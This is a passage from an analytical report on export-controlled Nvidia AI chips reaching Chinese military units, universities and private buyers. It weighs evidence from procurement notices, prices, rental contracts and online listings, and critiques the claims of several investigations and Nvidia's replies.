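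WireScreen also mapped 374 companies connected to the purchases. Some are publicly traded national firms, while others have a single employee and appear to only bid for the contracts of one buyer on the Entity List. WireScreen found one company whose capital had grown 64-fold and others whose owners changed in step with the buyer's purchasing cycle.

Costello takes these as signs of a network that adapted to the controls, and shell companies are useful for hiding a buyer. But some of the behaviour has more ordinary explanations. Probasco and colleagues found that many PLA requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. A new GPU trader could meet that condition by taking over an old food company and changing its name, even if it had nothing to hide. Higher registered capital may likewise make a small firm look fit for a big contract. It would help to know how many companies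 of this kind bid for uncontrolled goods, such as office computers. The network also includes firms that never offered a controlled chip. According to The Wire China, the companies had bid to supply both controlled and uncontrolled items, so 374 is not the number of firms selling diverted chips to the PLA.

### Password cracking and other stated uses

Most notices describe a machine but not its purpose. One exception is a January 2024 notice in which a Beijing unit of the Cyberspace Force sought four AI servers with A100s and required them to support hashcat, a password-cracking program.

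Computer systems normally store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password and very hard to reverse. Hashcat takes a stolen list of hashes, scrambles one guess after another in the same way, and looks for a match. GPUs suit this task because each guess is a small calculation that does not depend on the others.

The requirement is unusually good evidence of intended use, because a supplier could not meet it by accident and an office that only wanted to run a chatbot would have no reason to include it. Costello told The New York Times that the unit would most likely use the servers to break into protected accounts, and perhaps to train an AI system to hack. The notice is much stronger evidence of password cracking than of AI training. It does not show whose passwords the unit wanted to crack, since security teams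 run hashcat against their own organisations to find weak ones. Hashcat also works on gaming cards, so a buyer who specified A100s may have wanted the servers for other work as well.

A smaller uncertainty concerns the hardware. The *Times* describes servers with A100s, whereas WireScreen refers to "A100-class GPU servers", which could use a different chip of similar power.

In other cases the purpose has to be inferred from the other items in the order. Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023 together with security equipment from four American companies, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen considers this consistent with a test range for practising attacks. That is reasonable, since a Chinese cyber unit would probably rather practise against American firewalls than rely on them for protection, but the same equipment would also fit an ordinary, well-defended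 network.

The request for 16 H100s that CSET described is more explicit about its purpose. The laboratory wanted to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, presumably how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, and named the two Chinese language models it would use, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. A stated purpose shows only what the buyer planned at the time. The New York Times also raises the possibility that some military bodies wanted to take Nvidia chips apart to find weaknesses or copy them.

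### Did the chips arrive?

Costello told the *Times* that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The same article notes that suppliers had agreed to deliver the chips but that the records "do not document the final delivery". The Wire China also reports that the records do not establish whether controlled items reached the military. One of its examples is Sitonholy, the former Nvidia partner, which won a 780,000 yuan contract in 2022 to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. It is not publicly known whether the company fulfilled the contract.

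Costello is almost certainly right that the PLA has received some Nvidia chips, since it could buy them through resellers before the export controls, as CSET found for 2020. But those purchases were probably lawful. The claim that matters for export controls is that the PLA received chips the controls should have blocked.

The number of records also makes it likely that the PLA got some H100s. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of the 58 H100 records are separate awards and that each supplier independently had a 10% chance of delivering the chips. The probability of at least one delivery would be 88%, and the expected number of deliveries would be two. With a 30% chance each, the probability would be over 99.9% and the expected number would be six. The records can therefore make some deliveries very probable while leaving the quantity almost unknown. Even the 88% is probably too high, because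 suppliers who depend on the same smuggling route may all fail together.

Military buyers also probably wouldn't keep awarding contracts for years to companies that never delivered. Chinese law requires public buyers to check suppliers before an award (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*), but the PLA buys under separate rules.

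The records end with the award, so "irrefutably" overstates what they show. The overstatement grows as others repeat the findings. Tom's Hardware, relying on the *Times*, opens by saying the PLA "has been actively purchasing" Nvidia chips, although the *Times* had written that it "sought" them.

WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits commercially from a finding that Chinese company records expose military suppliers. In April 2026, WireScreen (2026) announced that its platform had been cleared for purchase on a US Department of War marketplace. This commercial interest is a reason to look more closely at how the company draws conclusions from the notices, where its wording is strongest, but not to think that it invented or misread the notices themselves. WireScreen openly reports the failed tenders in its announcement.

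None of the three studies accuses Nvidia of selling to the PLA. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew of the purchases. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, sees no indication that American firms supply the chips and thinks independent distributors probably do. Some companies in Nvidia's partner programme have won contracts with military buyers, but The Wire China, in *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, could not establish that each deal included Nvidia products.

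### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. After WireScreen published its findings, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it made no sense for the PLA to depend on American technology. In a statement to The Wire China, Nvidia dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

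"A few dozen" is too low for the number of chips the PLA asked for. The three H100 notices that CSET and Burgiss described total at least 28 chips. The four servers for the hashcat unit would add another 32 if they held eight A100s each, and WireScreen has 58 records for the H100 alone. A few dozen could still be right for deliveries, but the public records can't confirm it. Nvidia doesn't explain how it would know how many were delivered, given that the chips would have come through resellers it did not supply.

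The comparison with 100,000 chips is fair for companies that train the largest models, but the military notices are no evidence that the PLA is training such models. Much of what it wants to do is on a smaller scale. In *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military*, Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics calls a single server with eight GPUs "research lab-scale" and says it is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model whose weights are public for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. By that standard, even a few deliveries could matter to the unit that received them.

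Nvidia's argument about domestic chips is stronger. CSET found no orders for Chinese AI chips in 2020, but McFaul and Bresnick report that many of the newer notices require Chinese technology, and the PLA has awarded contracts to companies that use Huawei's chips. Bresnick, who favours strict controls, cites a forecast that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. He uses it to show how far China lags, since that output would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that Huawei's American competitors produce. But it is also far more chips than any known tender requests. If the PLA has first claim on them, it could probably meet its needs without Nvidia. Bresnick also notes that some military uses, particularly in computer vision, don't require advanced chips.

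The PLA's choice of chips depends on more than supply. PLA units were still asking for Nvidia products by name in 2025, despite the official preference for Chinese ones and the difficulty of finding a supplier. They may have had software written for Nvidia's chips, or found the Chinese alternatives too slow. Either way, they wanted something the domestic chips did not provide, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that American chips make no sense for the Chinese military.

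Counting tender notices for Nvidia chips cannot show whether the PLA relies on Nvidia, because that depends on Nvidia's share of the chips the PLA buys. To estimate that share, a researcher would need to compare these notices with those for Chinese chips year by year, and the estimate would still omit classified purchases. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not allow them to assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips.

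The PLA may also rely on Nvidia chips in a way that chip tenders would not show. In procurement records, it asks for systems built on commercial Chinese language models, including DeepSeek's, which the company trained on American-designed chips. A unit that ran such a model on Huawei hardware would benefit from Nvidia's chips without having bought any.

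## Purchases by universities and research institutes

Chinese universities and research institutes usually publish more about a purchase than the PLA does, often including a price that a researcher can divide by the number of chips. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, Reuters, April 2024) reviewed hundreds of tender documents and identified ten Chinese buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. The 11 little-known retailers mentioned earlier sold the chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and the Taiwanese company Gigabyte.

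Most of the known buyers were ordinary public bodies. TrendForce (2024), a Taiwanese market research firm, lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an AI institute in Shandong, two universities and the Hubei Earthquake Administration among them. Thubron reports in *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* that the tenders were worth between about $10,000 and $259,000. The lower figure is roughly the price of a single card. Reuters described the tenders as "fulfilled" between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, which probably means they were awarded in that period.

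### The makers' reply about old stock

Nvidia argued that the goods could predate the restrictions and called them "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide", which is plainly true of purchases by ten buyers. The three server makers said that they complied with the law. Super Micro added that the machines were older models and that the suppliers were not customers it knew of. Dell had found no evidence of shipping servers configured with the restricted chips but was still investigating.

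All of this could be true even if someone had diverted the chips. Small retailers tend to buy from distributors, so Super Micro wouldn't expect to know them. A reseller can also buy a Dell server without GPUs and install the cards itself. A legal expert told Reuters that the chips could have reached China without the manufacturer's knowledge.

The old-stock explanation is strongest for these months, because Reuters' period began only four weeks after A800 exports began to need a licence, and a retailer could easily have had some left. It is weaker for purchases made years later. In March 2026 Baptista reported that four universities had bought Super Micro servers with A100s over the past year. In July 2025 Harbin Institute of Technology announced the purchase of a system with eight A100s, and on 16 March 2026 Beihang University, an aerospace university in Beijing, announced the purchase of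 a workstation with four. By then, exports of the A100 to China had required a licence for more than three and a half years.

CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* points out that the A100 remained available until early 2024, so the servers may have been shipped legally. But that date applies worldwide, and the relevant date for a Chinese customer is August 2022. Dealers are unlikely to have kept new A100s in stock through the AI boom that followed. Cards removed from older Chinese data centres seem a more likely source, and those could have entered the country lawfully.

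Harbin and Beihang are both on the Entity List, so supplying them requires a US licence even if the goods were lawfully imported and are already in China. The same applies to the Shandong Computing Center.

This also applies to some of the purchases that C4ADS found for The New York Times in 2024. C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Several were on the Entity List, and the others were large state universities or research laboratories. The ratio of buyers to documents means little, because it depends on how many of the documents concerned computers.

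### Purchases since mid-2025

The H200 is a better test of the controls than the A100, because it could not lawfully be sold to China before Nvidia's first licence in February 2026. Reuters' *How Chinese are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* (2025) drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers and reported that dozens of universities and institutes had bought H200s or tried to.

In a November 2025 paper, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities stated that they had used four H200s to train a model that detects AI-generated images. This is good evidence of use, which an award notice can't provide, although the team could have rented the chips or used a machine abroad. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight H200s. This is more direct evidence of possession, but he had some reason to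 exaggerate because, as Reuters noted, chips help to attract researchers.

The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS counted were worth 11,942,350 yuan (about $1.7 million). In September, the follow-up report, C4ADS (2026), repeated the figure and argued that it almost certainly understates the true volume, since it covers about six months and only chips named in the documents. That is right for purchases, but not necessarily for deliveries.

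The four examples that C4ADS published are weaker evidence than its total suggests. Only one is an awarded contract for named, restricted GPUs, the four A100s for the state telecommunications institute. The Peking University award names no GPU, and Minzu University of China, which specialises in ethnic minorities, bought a "facial recognition server" whose chips C4ADS does not identify. The Shanghai Maritime University example is a tender without an award, for ten RTX 4090 gaming cards and two A800s. If the 56 chips include those 12, excluding them leaves only 44.

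C4ADS also reads too much deception into some of the purchases. It describes the GPUs as "hidden inside large orders", but universities often buy everything at once when they equip a laboratory. It also accuses universities of using their academic status to justify imports. By its own account, however, regional Chinese resellers handled many of the sales, and a university does not need to justify an import when it buys from a domestic reseller.

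WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) covers only Tsinghua University in Beijing. It examined 54 procurement records from November 2025 to May 2026 and found that the university had awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s. Only the H100s are strong evidence of diversion, since the A100s could be old and the RTX 5090s could be the China-market version. WireScreen describes all 54 records as involving advanced AI infrastructure, but some may not have included a controlled chip.

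In the study's press release (WireScreen, 2026), chief executive David Barboza says that advanced hardware "continues to reach" Tsinghua. The company also says in the release that it does not conclude whether deliveries occurred or how suppliers got the equipment, and the records support only this second statement.

Tsinghua's suppliers ranged from established server companies to newly founded firms. Whether a firm is an official Nvidia partner doesn't seem to indicate whether it deals with sensitive buyers. The Wire China found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese firms that Nvidia names as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply buyers on the Entity List, though some of the deals may not have involved Nvidia products.

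Some universities described the chips they wanted without naming them. In a study of tenders from at least seven institutions, Cheung and his co-author Kai-shing Lau found requests for "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory. Live in the Future, a website that summarised the study, names Jilin University and three others. It states that only the H200 has that much memory, but Chinese dealers have also advertised H20s with 141 GB. A required speed would distinguish the two chips. A file from Guangxi Government Procurement specifies eight GPUs with at least 141 GB and a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, which matches Nvidia's figure for the H200 and is far beyond the H20.

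The most detailed account of recent purchases is Baptista's November 2026 report for Reuters, which covers 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. The records show universities and institutes buying restricted chips or renting time on them. The main case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. On 21 October the university announced that its management school had bought two H200s from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for which Reuters could find no contact details.

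This notice identifies the product better than most. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) reports that it specifies an "H200 141G PCIe", a card that plugs into an ordinary server slot. The notice gives no information on delivery or origin. By October an H200 could have entered China under licence, but exporters who use the January policy must certify that no party listed under the relevant section of the rules is involved, which excludes this university. If the cards arrived, either someone smuggled them or a licensed buyer's chips went to a customer who should not have had them. The university could conceivably have been granted an exception, but this is very unlikely.

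Eight days after Baptista's article, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted Nvidia chips in recent years, two of them in the last few months. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes these findings. On the same day, Scripps News published Yang's (2026) *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, which almost certainly covers the same investigation as CNN's report.

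### How far the studies overlap

All these studies use the same kind of public record, and several cover the same months, so adding their results together would count some purchases twice.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Stage of the purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptista and colleagues, April 2024 | 20 November 2023 to 28 February 2024 | 10 buyers | Awards |
| C4ADS for The New York Times, August 2024 | After October 2022 | 12 buyers | Described as purchases |
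| Reuters, December 2025 | Mostly 2025 | Over 100 tenders and papers | Purchases, open tenders and use in research |
| Baptista, March 2026 | 2025 and early 2026 | 4 buyers of Super Micro servers | Purchases; 2 unclear cases kept separate |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | From June 2025 for H200s | 7 universities seeking H200s | Outcome unclear |
| WireScreen, June 2026 | November 2025 to May 2026 | 54 procurements by Tsinghua | Awards |
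| C4ADS, July and September 2026 | 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026 | 56 chips | Contracts; one open tender among the examples |
| Baptista, November 2026 | 2026 | 26 records | Purchases and rentals |
| CNN, as quoted by Political Wire, November 2026 | "Recent years" | At least 6 listed universities | Purchases reported by the universities |

The two searches from 2024 are the hardest to separate. The period C4ADS searched includes all of the period Reuters searched, so the ten buyers in one and the 12 in the other could be mostly the same institutions. The CNN story probably overlaps with Baptista's, since Northwestern Polytechnical fits the description of a listed university that had bought chips in the previous few months.

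Overlap between reports can also be useful. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school was seeking to rent H200s. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven universities in its review had succeeded, but Baptista's records show that the same school had awarded two H200 rental contracts in January. The two reports probably describe the same purchases at different stages, and together they show that the school found suppliers.

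C4ADS searched carefully but seems to have missed Harbin's eight A100s. The notice dates from July 2025, within the period C4ADS studied, but C4ADS lists its buyers' cities as Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing. If that list is complete, its 56 chips do not include Harbin's.

The purchases with a known number of chips total roughly 88 chips. Baptista's November article describes 20, C4ADS counted 56, and the Harbin and Beihang servers add eight and four. But the C4ADS figure may include the 12 chips from the open tender and Harbin's eight, and perhaps also six A100s that a Shenzhen institution bought in January. If all of these were counted twice, the total would be 62. Both totals leave out Tsinghua, because WireScreen counted procurements instead of chips, and two of the four universities in Baptista's March article.

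Either total is small. One tender that Reuters found, from a company owned by the government of Binhai county in Jiangsu province, was for 384 H200s. University records are good evidence that controlled chips are on sale in China, but the purchases they record make up very little of the trade.

### What prices can suggest

The purchases in Baptista's November article allow a comparison of prices within a single year. Dollar figures use the article's exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

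| Buyer, 2026 | Goods | Total (yuan) | Per chip (yuan) | Per chip (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical, October | 2 H200s | 874,700 | 437,350 | 61,500 |
| Shenzhen University, September | 3 H100s | 769,800 | 256,600 | 36,100 |
| Wuhan University of Technology, June | Server with one H100 | 355,000 | 355,000, with the server | 49,900 |
| Beihang University, April | 4 A800s | 489,000 | 122,250 | 17,200 |
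| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 | 86,000 | 12,100 |
| Public institution in Shenzhen, January | 6 A100s | 484,800 | 80,800 | 11,400 |

The prices are consistent with one another. Newer and faster chips cost more, and the two A100 prices, from different cities, are within 7% of each other. The H100 server cost about 98,000 yuan more than a separate H100, which is a believable price for the rest of the machine. This suggests an established market in which the goods are what the notices describe. An "H200" offered for 80,000 yuan would most likely have been a typing error or a fake.

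Beihang paid at least 40% more per A800 than the other two buyers paid per A100, although the A800 has slower links and should not cost more. The A800 is a newer product, so Beihang may have bought unused cards while the others bought used ones. But Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 GB of memory, and the articles don't specify which version the other two bought. Beihang's price might also include a workstation or a long warranty. The original notices may settle some of this, and if they required new goods, that would be better evidence of the cards' condition than any price.

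The A100 prices are compatible with the second-hand GPUs that Nvidia mentioned in its reply about the PLA, but the H200 price is harder to reconcile with used stock. BuyDirectNY, a New York dealer, lists a new H200 at $49,449 (*NVIDIA H200 SXM5 141GB AI Accelerator Module*), about $12,000 less than Northwestern Polytechnical paid. A university would not normally pay more for a used card than a new one costs, unless new ones were unavailable.

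The same comparison is too weak to show that the university paid extra for a smuggled card. Chinese prices normally include 13% value-added tax, and removing it reduces the difference from 24% to about 10%. American asking prices also vary widely. The price in ChannelOnline's *Lenovo* listing for an H200 card is $141,430, more than twice what the university paid. Both listings are undated, and the New York listing is for a module that fits a different kind of server.

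C4ADS' total averages about 213,000 yuan per chip, more than twice the price of an A100. The 56 chips therefore probably include some H100s or H200s, unless the total also covers the servers containing them.

Prices are least useful before a contract is awarded. The Guangxi file sets a ceiling of 3.705 million yuan for eight GPUs, their server, a scheduling platform with three more machines, and five years of maintenance. Eight H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical's price would cost 3.5 million yuan, leaving about 206,000 yuan for everything else. The buyer may have had a cheaper quotation, or the budget may be too low for the tender to succeed.

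### Rented computing

Universities that need H200s for a few months can rent them instead of buying them. Northwestern Polytechnical signed five contracts for rented computing in 2026. In two of them, worth 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, its cybersecurity school rented a server with eight H200s for seven months to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The university also rented eight A100s and eight A800s, and another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan under a contract that required at least 24 A100s.

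These contracts cover at least 56 chips, coincidentally the same number as C4ADS' total for purchases by all universities and institutes. Only the two cards for the management school were purchased. The other chips were rented, and adding them to a count of purchases could count shared servers more than once.

Renting makes more financial sense than buying. If the server runs around the clock, 441,700 yuan for seven months comes to about 10.8 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan that the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to pay for H800s. Buying eight H200s at the management school's price would cost as much as four and a half years of rent, and the buyer would also have to pay for electricity and maintenance. As more universities notice this, purchase records could decline while use of the chips grows.

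Procurement notices can't be used to trace chips in the usual way when a university rents computing power, because the notice describes a service. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *数据分析与表示GPU算力及配套技术服务*, a tender for GPU computing, requires fast processors, large storage and stable remote access. A supplier can meet these terms without sending any chips to the campus, so the university has no delivery to confirm and no serial numbers to check. According to Baptista, the records offered little information about where the rented servers were or where the chips had come from.

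Whether chips were diverted can depend on where the servers were. Northwestern Polytechnical awarded its H200 rentals in January, before Nvidia had a licence to sell the chip in China. If the servers were on the mainland from the start, the chips were almost certainly diverted. If they were in Malaysia, a company with no Chinese parent could have lawfully imported the chips and rented them to Chinese customers. The January policy requires exporters to keep listed organisations from using licensed chips remotely, but this applies only to chips exported under the policy. Even the new rule on remote access may not affect rentals this small, because 16 H200s are less than 3% of its data-centre threshold.

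The PLA rents computing too. According to WireScreen, the Joint Logistics Support Force, which runs military supply and medical services, awarded a framework contract for GPU machine-hours to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing time. The contract is worth 20 million yuan. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for two million hours, enough to run about 230 chips for a year. The real number could be very different, because the military may use less than the contract allows and cheaper chips have lower rates.

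WireScreen concludes that the arrangement leaves no shipment to stop at the border, because the military can send its work to controlled hardware that stays in a Chinese data centre. This is true of the contract with the PLA, but if the data centre has controlled chips, they crossed a border at some point, and the company that imported them may have left its own traces. An investigator then has to trace the provider, which may be a private company that publishes no procurement notices. If the provider combines computing from many places, as WireScreen says Paratera does, the machines may belong to someone else, which could add another step.

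### Defence links and military use

Reports on these purchases often describe the buyer as linked to the military, but that label covers very different institutions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute keeps a public tracker of China's defence-linked universities, which includes more than 180 institutions according to the institute's *CDUT Monthly Newsletter April 2026* (2026). In discussing a medical AI platform at a hospital, C4ADS cites the tracker to say that Peking University has "indirect ties" to the defence industry. Such loose ties reveal very little about what a particular server is used for.

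Beihang, Harbin and Northwestern Polytechnical are much closer to the armed forces. They belong to the Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of elite universities with a long record of weapons research. But they also teach civilian subjects, and the two H200s went to a management school. Nothing in the notice suggests that the school shares them with a missile laboratory, though it might.

The H200 rentals are more suggestive of military use. According to Bloomberg, Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school says that it carries out important national cyber tasks and that many of its graduates go on to military units. Work on language models there could well serve the PLA, though the contracts would look the same if the school only wanted to publish papers. The rental of 24 A100s was for simulations of structures and fluid dynamics, which an aerospace university might use to design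 a missile or a civilian aircraft. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, told Baptista more generally that faster research "may in turn help improve China's weapons design".

An investigator doesn't need to prove military use to show a breach when the buyer is on the Entity List, because the licence requirement applies to the institution whatever it does with the chips. Evidence of military use matters more for the policy debate and for buyers that are not on the list.

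The PLA Air Force Medical University in Xi'an is an exception. It is part of the armed forces, so any chip it uses has a military user. Reuters found that the university issued a tender in August 2025 for eight H200s, to train language models for medical AI and research on biosurveillance, the monitoring of disease outbreaks and other biological threats. Reuters did not report whether the university found a supplier.

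## Distributor listings and online advertisements

Procurement notices leave out private buyers, so advertisements are one of the few public traces of the private trade. A company that sells H100s to start-ups has to find customers, and it can advertise openly because the sale breaks no Chinese law. In July 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that vendors had been promoting B200s on TikTok and RedNote since May. But sellers write advertisements to win customers, and much of what they claim is hard to verify.

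### Reading and checking a listing

A listing usually names a model and gives a way to reach the seller. It may also include a price, a quantity, a delivery time and photographs. An investigator can save a copy of the page in case the seller deletes it, then check each of these details.

Some listings describe the model precisely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites an archived advertisement for an Inspur server with eight 80 GB H100s, which a researcher can compare with Inspur's catalogue. Grunewald and Fist think such advertisements for Chinese-brand servers suggest that smugglers also bring loose GPUs into China for assembly. An advertisement that lists only an "H100" could be for a card that fits an ordinary server or a module that needs Nvidia's multi-chip board. A seller who can't tell a customer which it is probably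 doesn't have an H100 to sell.

The asking price should be close to what public buyers have recently paid. Shenzhen University paid 256,600 yuan per H100 in September 2026, so a seller who asked 60,000 yuan that month probably had a fake card, a broken card or no card to sell. Some sellers list a token price, such as 1 yuan, and negotiate in private. A researcher has to remove these prices before calculating an average.

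Stated stock and delivery time are best read together. A seller with 50 servers in a Shenzhen warehouse can ship them within days, but one who promises 50 servers in six weeks may intend to order them after a customer pays a deposit.

A reverse image search shows whether a photograph has appeared elsewhere. A picture that another shop used a year earlier is not evidence of what this seller has in stock. An original photograph may show a part number, which helps identify the version, or a serial number. The serial number is potentially the most useful clue in a listing because the manufacturer may be able to look up the first buyer, though outsiders usually can't. Even an original photograph doesn't prove that the seller has the machine, because it may belong to someone else.

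Identifying the seller takes the most work. Businesses that sell online in China must display their registration details, which lead to the company register, but a forum post may give only a nickname and a phone number. The Wire China used several other identifiers in its July 2026 investigation of Nvidia's Chinese partners. One partner, Changkuai Computing, says it was founded in 2023, but its website's licence number belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. Changkuai's ten patent applications also name the same three people as patents filed by the server maker Sugon, Hygon's top shareholder. One matching name would be weak evidence in China, where many people share names, but three together are unlikely to be a coincidence.

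Such links do not always mean ownership. Another partner, Rithmax, registered with phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and it markets four of its servers in Inspur's words. But company records show that Rithmax's major investors are funds of the Xiamen local government. The two firms probably work together or share staff.

### The search that found 132 listings

Grunewald and Fist produced the best-known count of listings, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in June 2025. They ran automated searches on Baidu Tieba, a web forum also used as a marketplace, and on two large shopping sites, JD.com and Taobao. They then read each result to see whether the seller claimed to offer a controlled chip, and were left with 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards.

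The search covered only H100 and H200 products. This was a good choice because the old-stock explanation doesn't apply to either chip. But it leaves out A100s and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how many GPUs they had in stock, with averages of about 1,200 for server listings and 400 for card listings. Grunewald and Fist used these figures to derive a total of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but they call the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

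They are right to be cautious. Multiplying 57 by 1,200 and 75 by 400 and adding the results gives 98,400, so they seem to have applied the averages to every listing, including those that stated no stock. Sellers who mention a quantity probably have, or claim to have, more than those who don't. A single exaggerated claim can also distort an average. If three sellers claimed 50, 50 and 100 GPUs and a fourth claimed 4,600, the average would be 1,200.

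Duplicate listings may also inflate the total. Grunewald and Fist do not mention removing them, although they acknowledge that some vendors may run several storefronts. They put the number of sellers at about 70, which implies nearly two listings each. If a seller's two listings describe the same servers, the total counts those servers twice.

The total would also require an implausible amount of money. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) put the price of a server with eight high-end chips at around $300,000. At that price, 100,000 chips would be worth $3.75 billion, or more than $50 million for each of 70 sellers. Few businesses that advertise on a web forum could finance that much stock. The sellers were more likely advertising quantities they hoped to obtain from suppliers.

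Grunewald and Fist recommend treating the listings mainly as evidence that a smuggling market exists. The listings are strong evidence of that, since 13 would be genuine even if nine in ten were fake. Even fake listings are some evidence of a market, because a fake advertisement works best where buyers believe that real chips are on sale.

### Nvidia's partners and their customers

Nvidia's website lists almost 1,000 partner firms worldwide, so it is easy to check whether a seller is among them. The result is harder to interpret, because an unlisted reseller may have bought lawful goods from a listed partner, and a listed partner may sell only products that need no licence. One partner, Shanghai Pusai Electronics, stated on its website in 2025 that its servers were compatible with A100s and H100s, which does not mean that it supplied the chips.

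The Wire China found the 23 or more partners mentioned earlier by comparing this directory with a WireScreen database of Chinese procurement records. It looked for contracts that partners had won since 2022 from three kinds of buyer: organisations on the Entity List, subsidiaries of sanctioned defence contractors, and buyers whose names are withheld from the official data, which often indicates a sensitive state body. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000).

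The cases are strongest where the buyer described the chips. Amax Information Technologies, a Suzhou subsidiary of a Taiwanese company, won more than 7 million yuan in contracts from four of the Seven Sons universities. The largest, worth 3.25 million yuan, was for servers with chips that matched Nvidia specifications. Shandong Yiran, one of the weakest cases, had supplied a naval aviation university in 2020 but told The Wire China that none of its military-linked deals had included Nvidia products. It was one of only two suppliers that replied.

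A match may not involve Nvidia goods, and The Wire China cautions in its note on method that awards "do not indicate that products were ultimately delivered". Even if an Nvidia product was delivered, the sale might have been lawful. According to the article, companies in China can sell some Nvidia products to listed universities if the goods come from outside the United States, fall below certain technical limits and contain few controlled inputs.

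A less obvious weakness is that The Wire China used Nvidia's directory as it stood in July 2026 for contracts going back to 2022. A firm that won a contract in 2023 may have become a partner later. The directory also omits former partners, including Inspur. Archived copies would show which firms were partners on the date of each award.

Nvidia replied that companies are free to join the network, but "that does not mean they receive products from us". It did not answer questions about how it vets its Chinese partners or whether it knew that about a fifth of them had sought such customers. The reply is fair about the directory, but it also means that a listing there is poor evidence of a supply relationship.

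A letter of authorisation is better evidence. SinoInfo, a Beijing reseller, has posted one in which an Nvidia executive approves it to sell data-centre products in mainland China, subject to limits on destinations, users and uses. Just below the letter, SinoInfo names two of China's largest missile and space contractors as partners. This gives an investigator a reason to search for contracts between SinoInfo and the two companies, though the page does not show that SinoInfo sold them Nvidia products.

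### Advertised chips that may not exist

Many people who offer chips do not own any. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026), a Chinese business magazine article, follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s, a Blackwell chip too powerful for the January 2026 licensing policy. Some people had told him that the city held 1,000 of them. One night he joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of B300 servers was supposedly staying, but everyone he asked was another middleman. After two months he had not closed a deal.

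A chain of middlemen can multiply the apparent supply. Suppose one owner has ten servers and tells five brokers, each of whom tells two more. If all 15 brokers advertise the ten servers, their listings will add up to 150. Identical quantities, configurations and photographs suggest that listings describe the same servers, but a broker who rewrites the text and rounds up the number will look like an independent seller.

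The seller may also have a China-market version instead of the advertised chip, or a card that isn't new. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a report from travels around Asia, describes repair shops in China that salvage components from dead controlled GPUs and modify them by hand. A working card could therefore contain parts from a GPU that entered China lawfully years ago.

The vendors that DIGITIMES described reduced the buyer's risk by offering testing and after-sales support, which a seller of fakes would find hard to provide. But an offer to test is only an advertising claim until a customer takes it up.

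Other chips never appear in advertisements. Grunewald and Fist note that large buyers can get lower prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating with suppliers further up the chain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds that resellers are visible partly because they need clients, while a company that arranges its own imports doesn't need any. Listings can therefore miss large deals entirely and overstate the share of small ones.

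### What asking prices reveal about supply

Prices are useful because they don't depend on how many people advertise the same server. If chips become scarcer and demand stays the same, prices should rise. The best-documented price series is for a server with eight B300s, though the reports vary in quality. 财经杂志 asked several traders in Shenzhen. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026) relays interviews by the *Financial Times*, and *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) relays reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. The June figure comes from *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (快科技, 2026), which cites only unnamed trade media, and the November figure comes from *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

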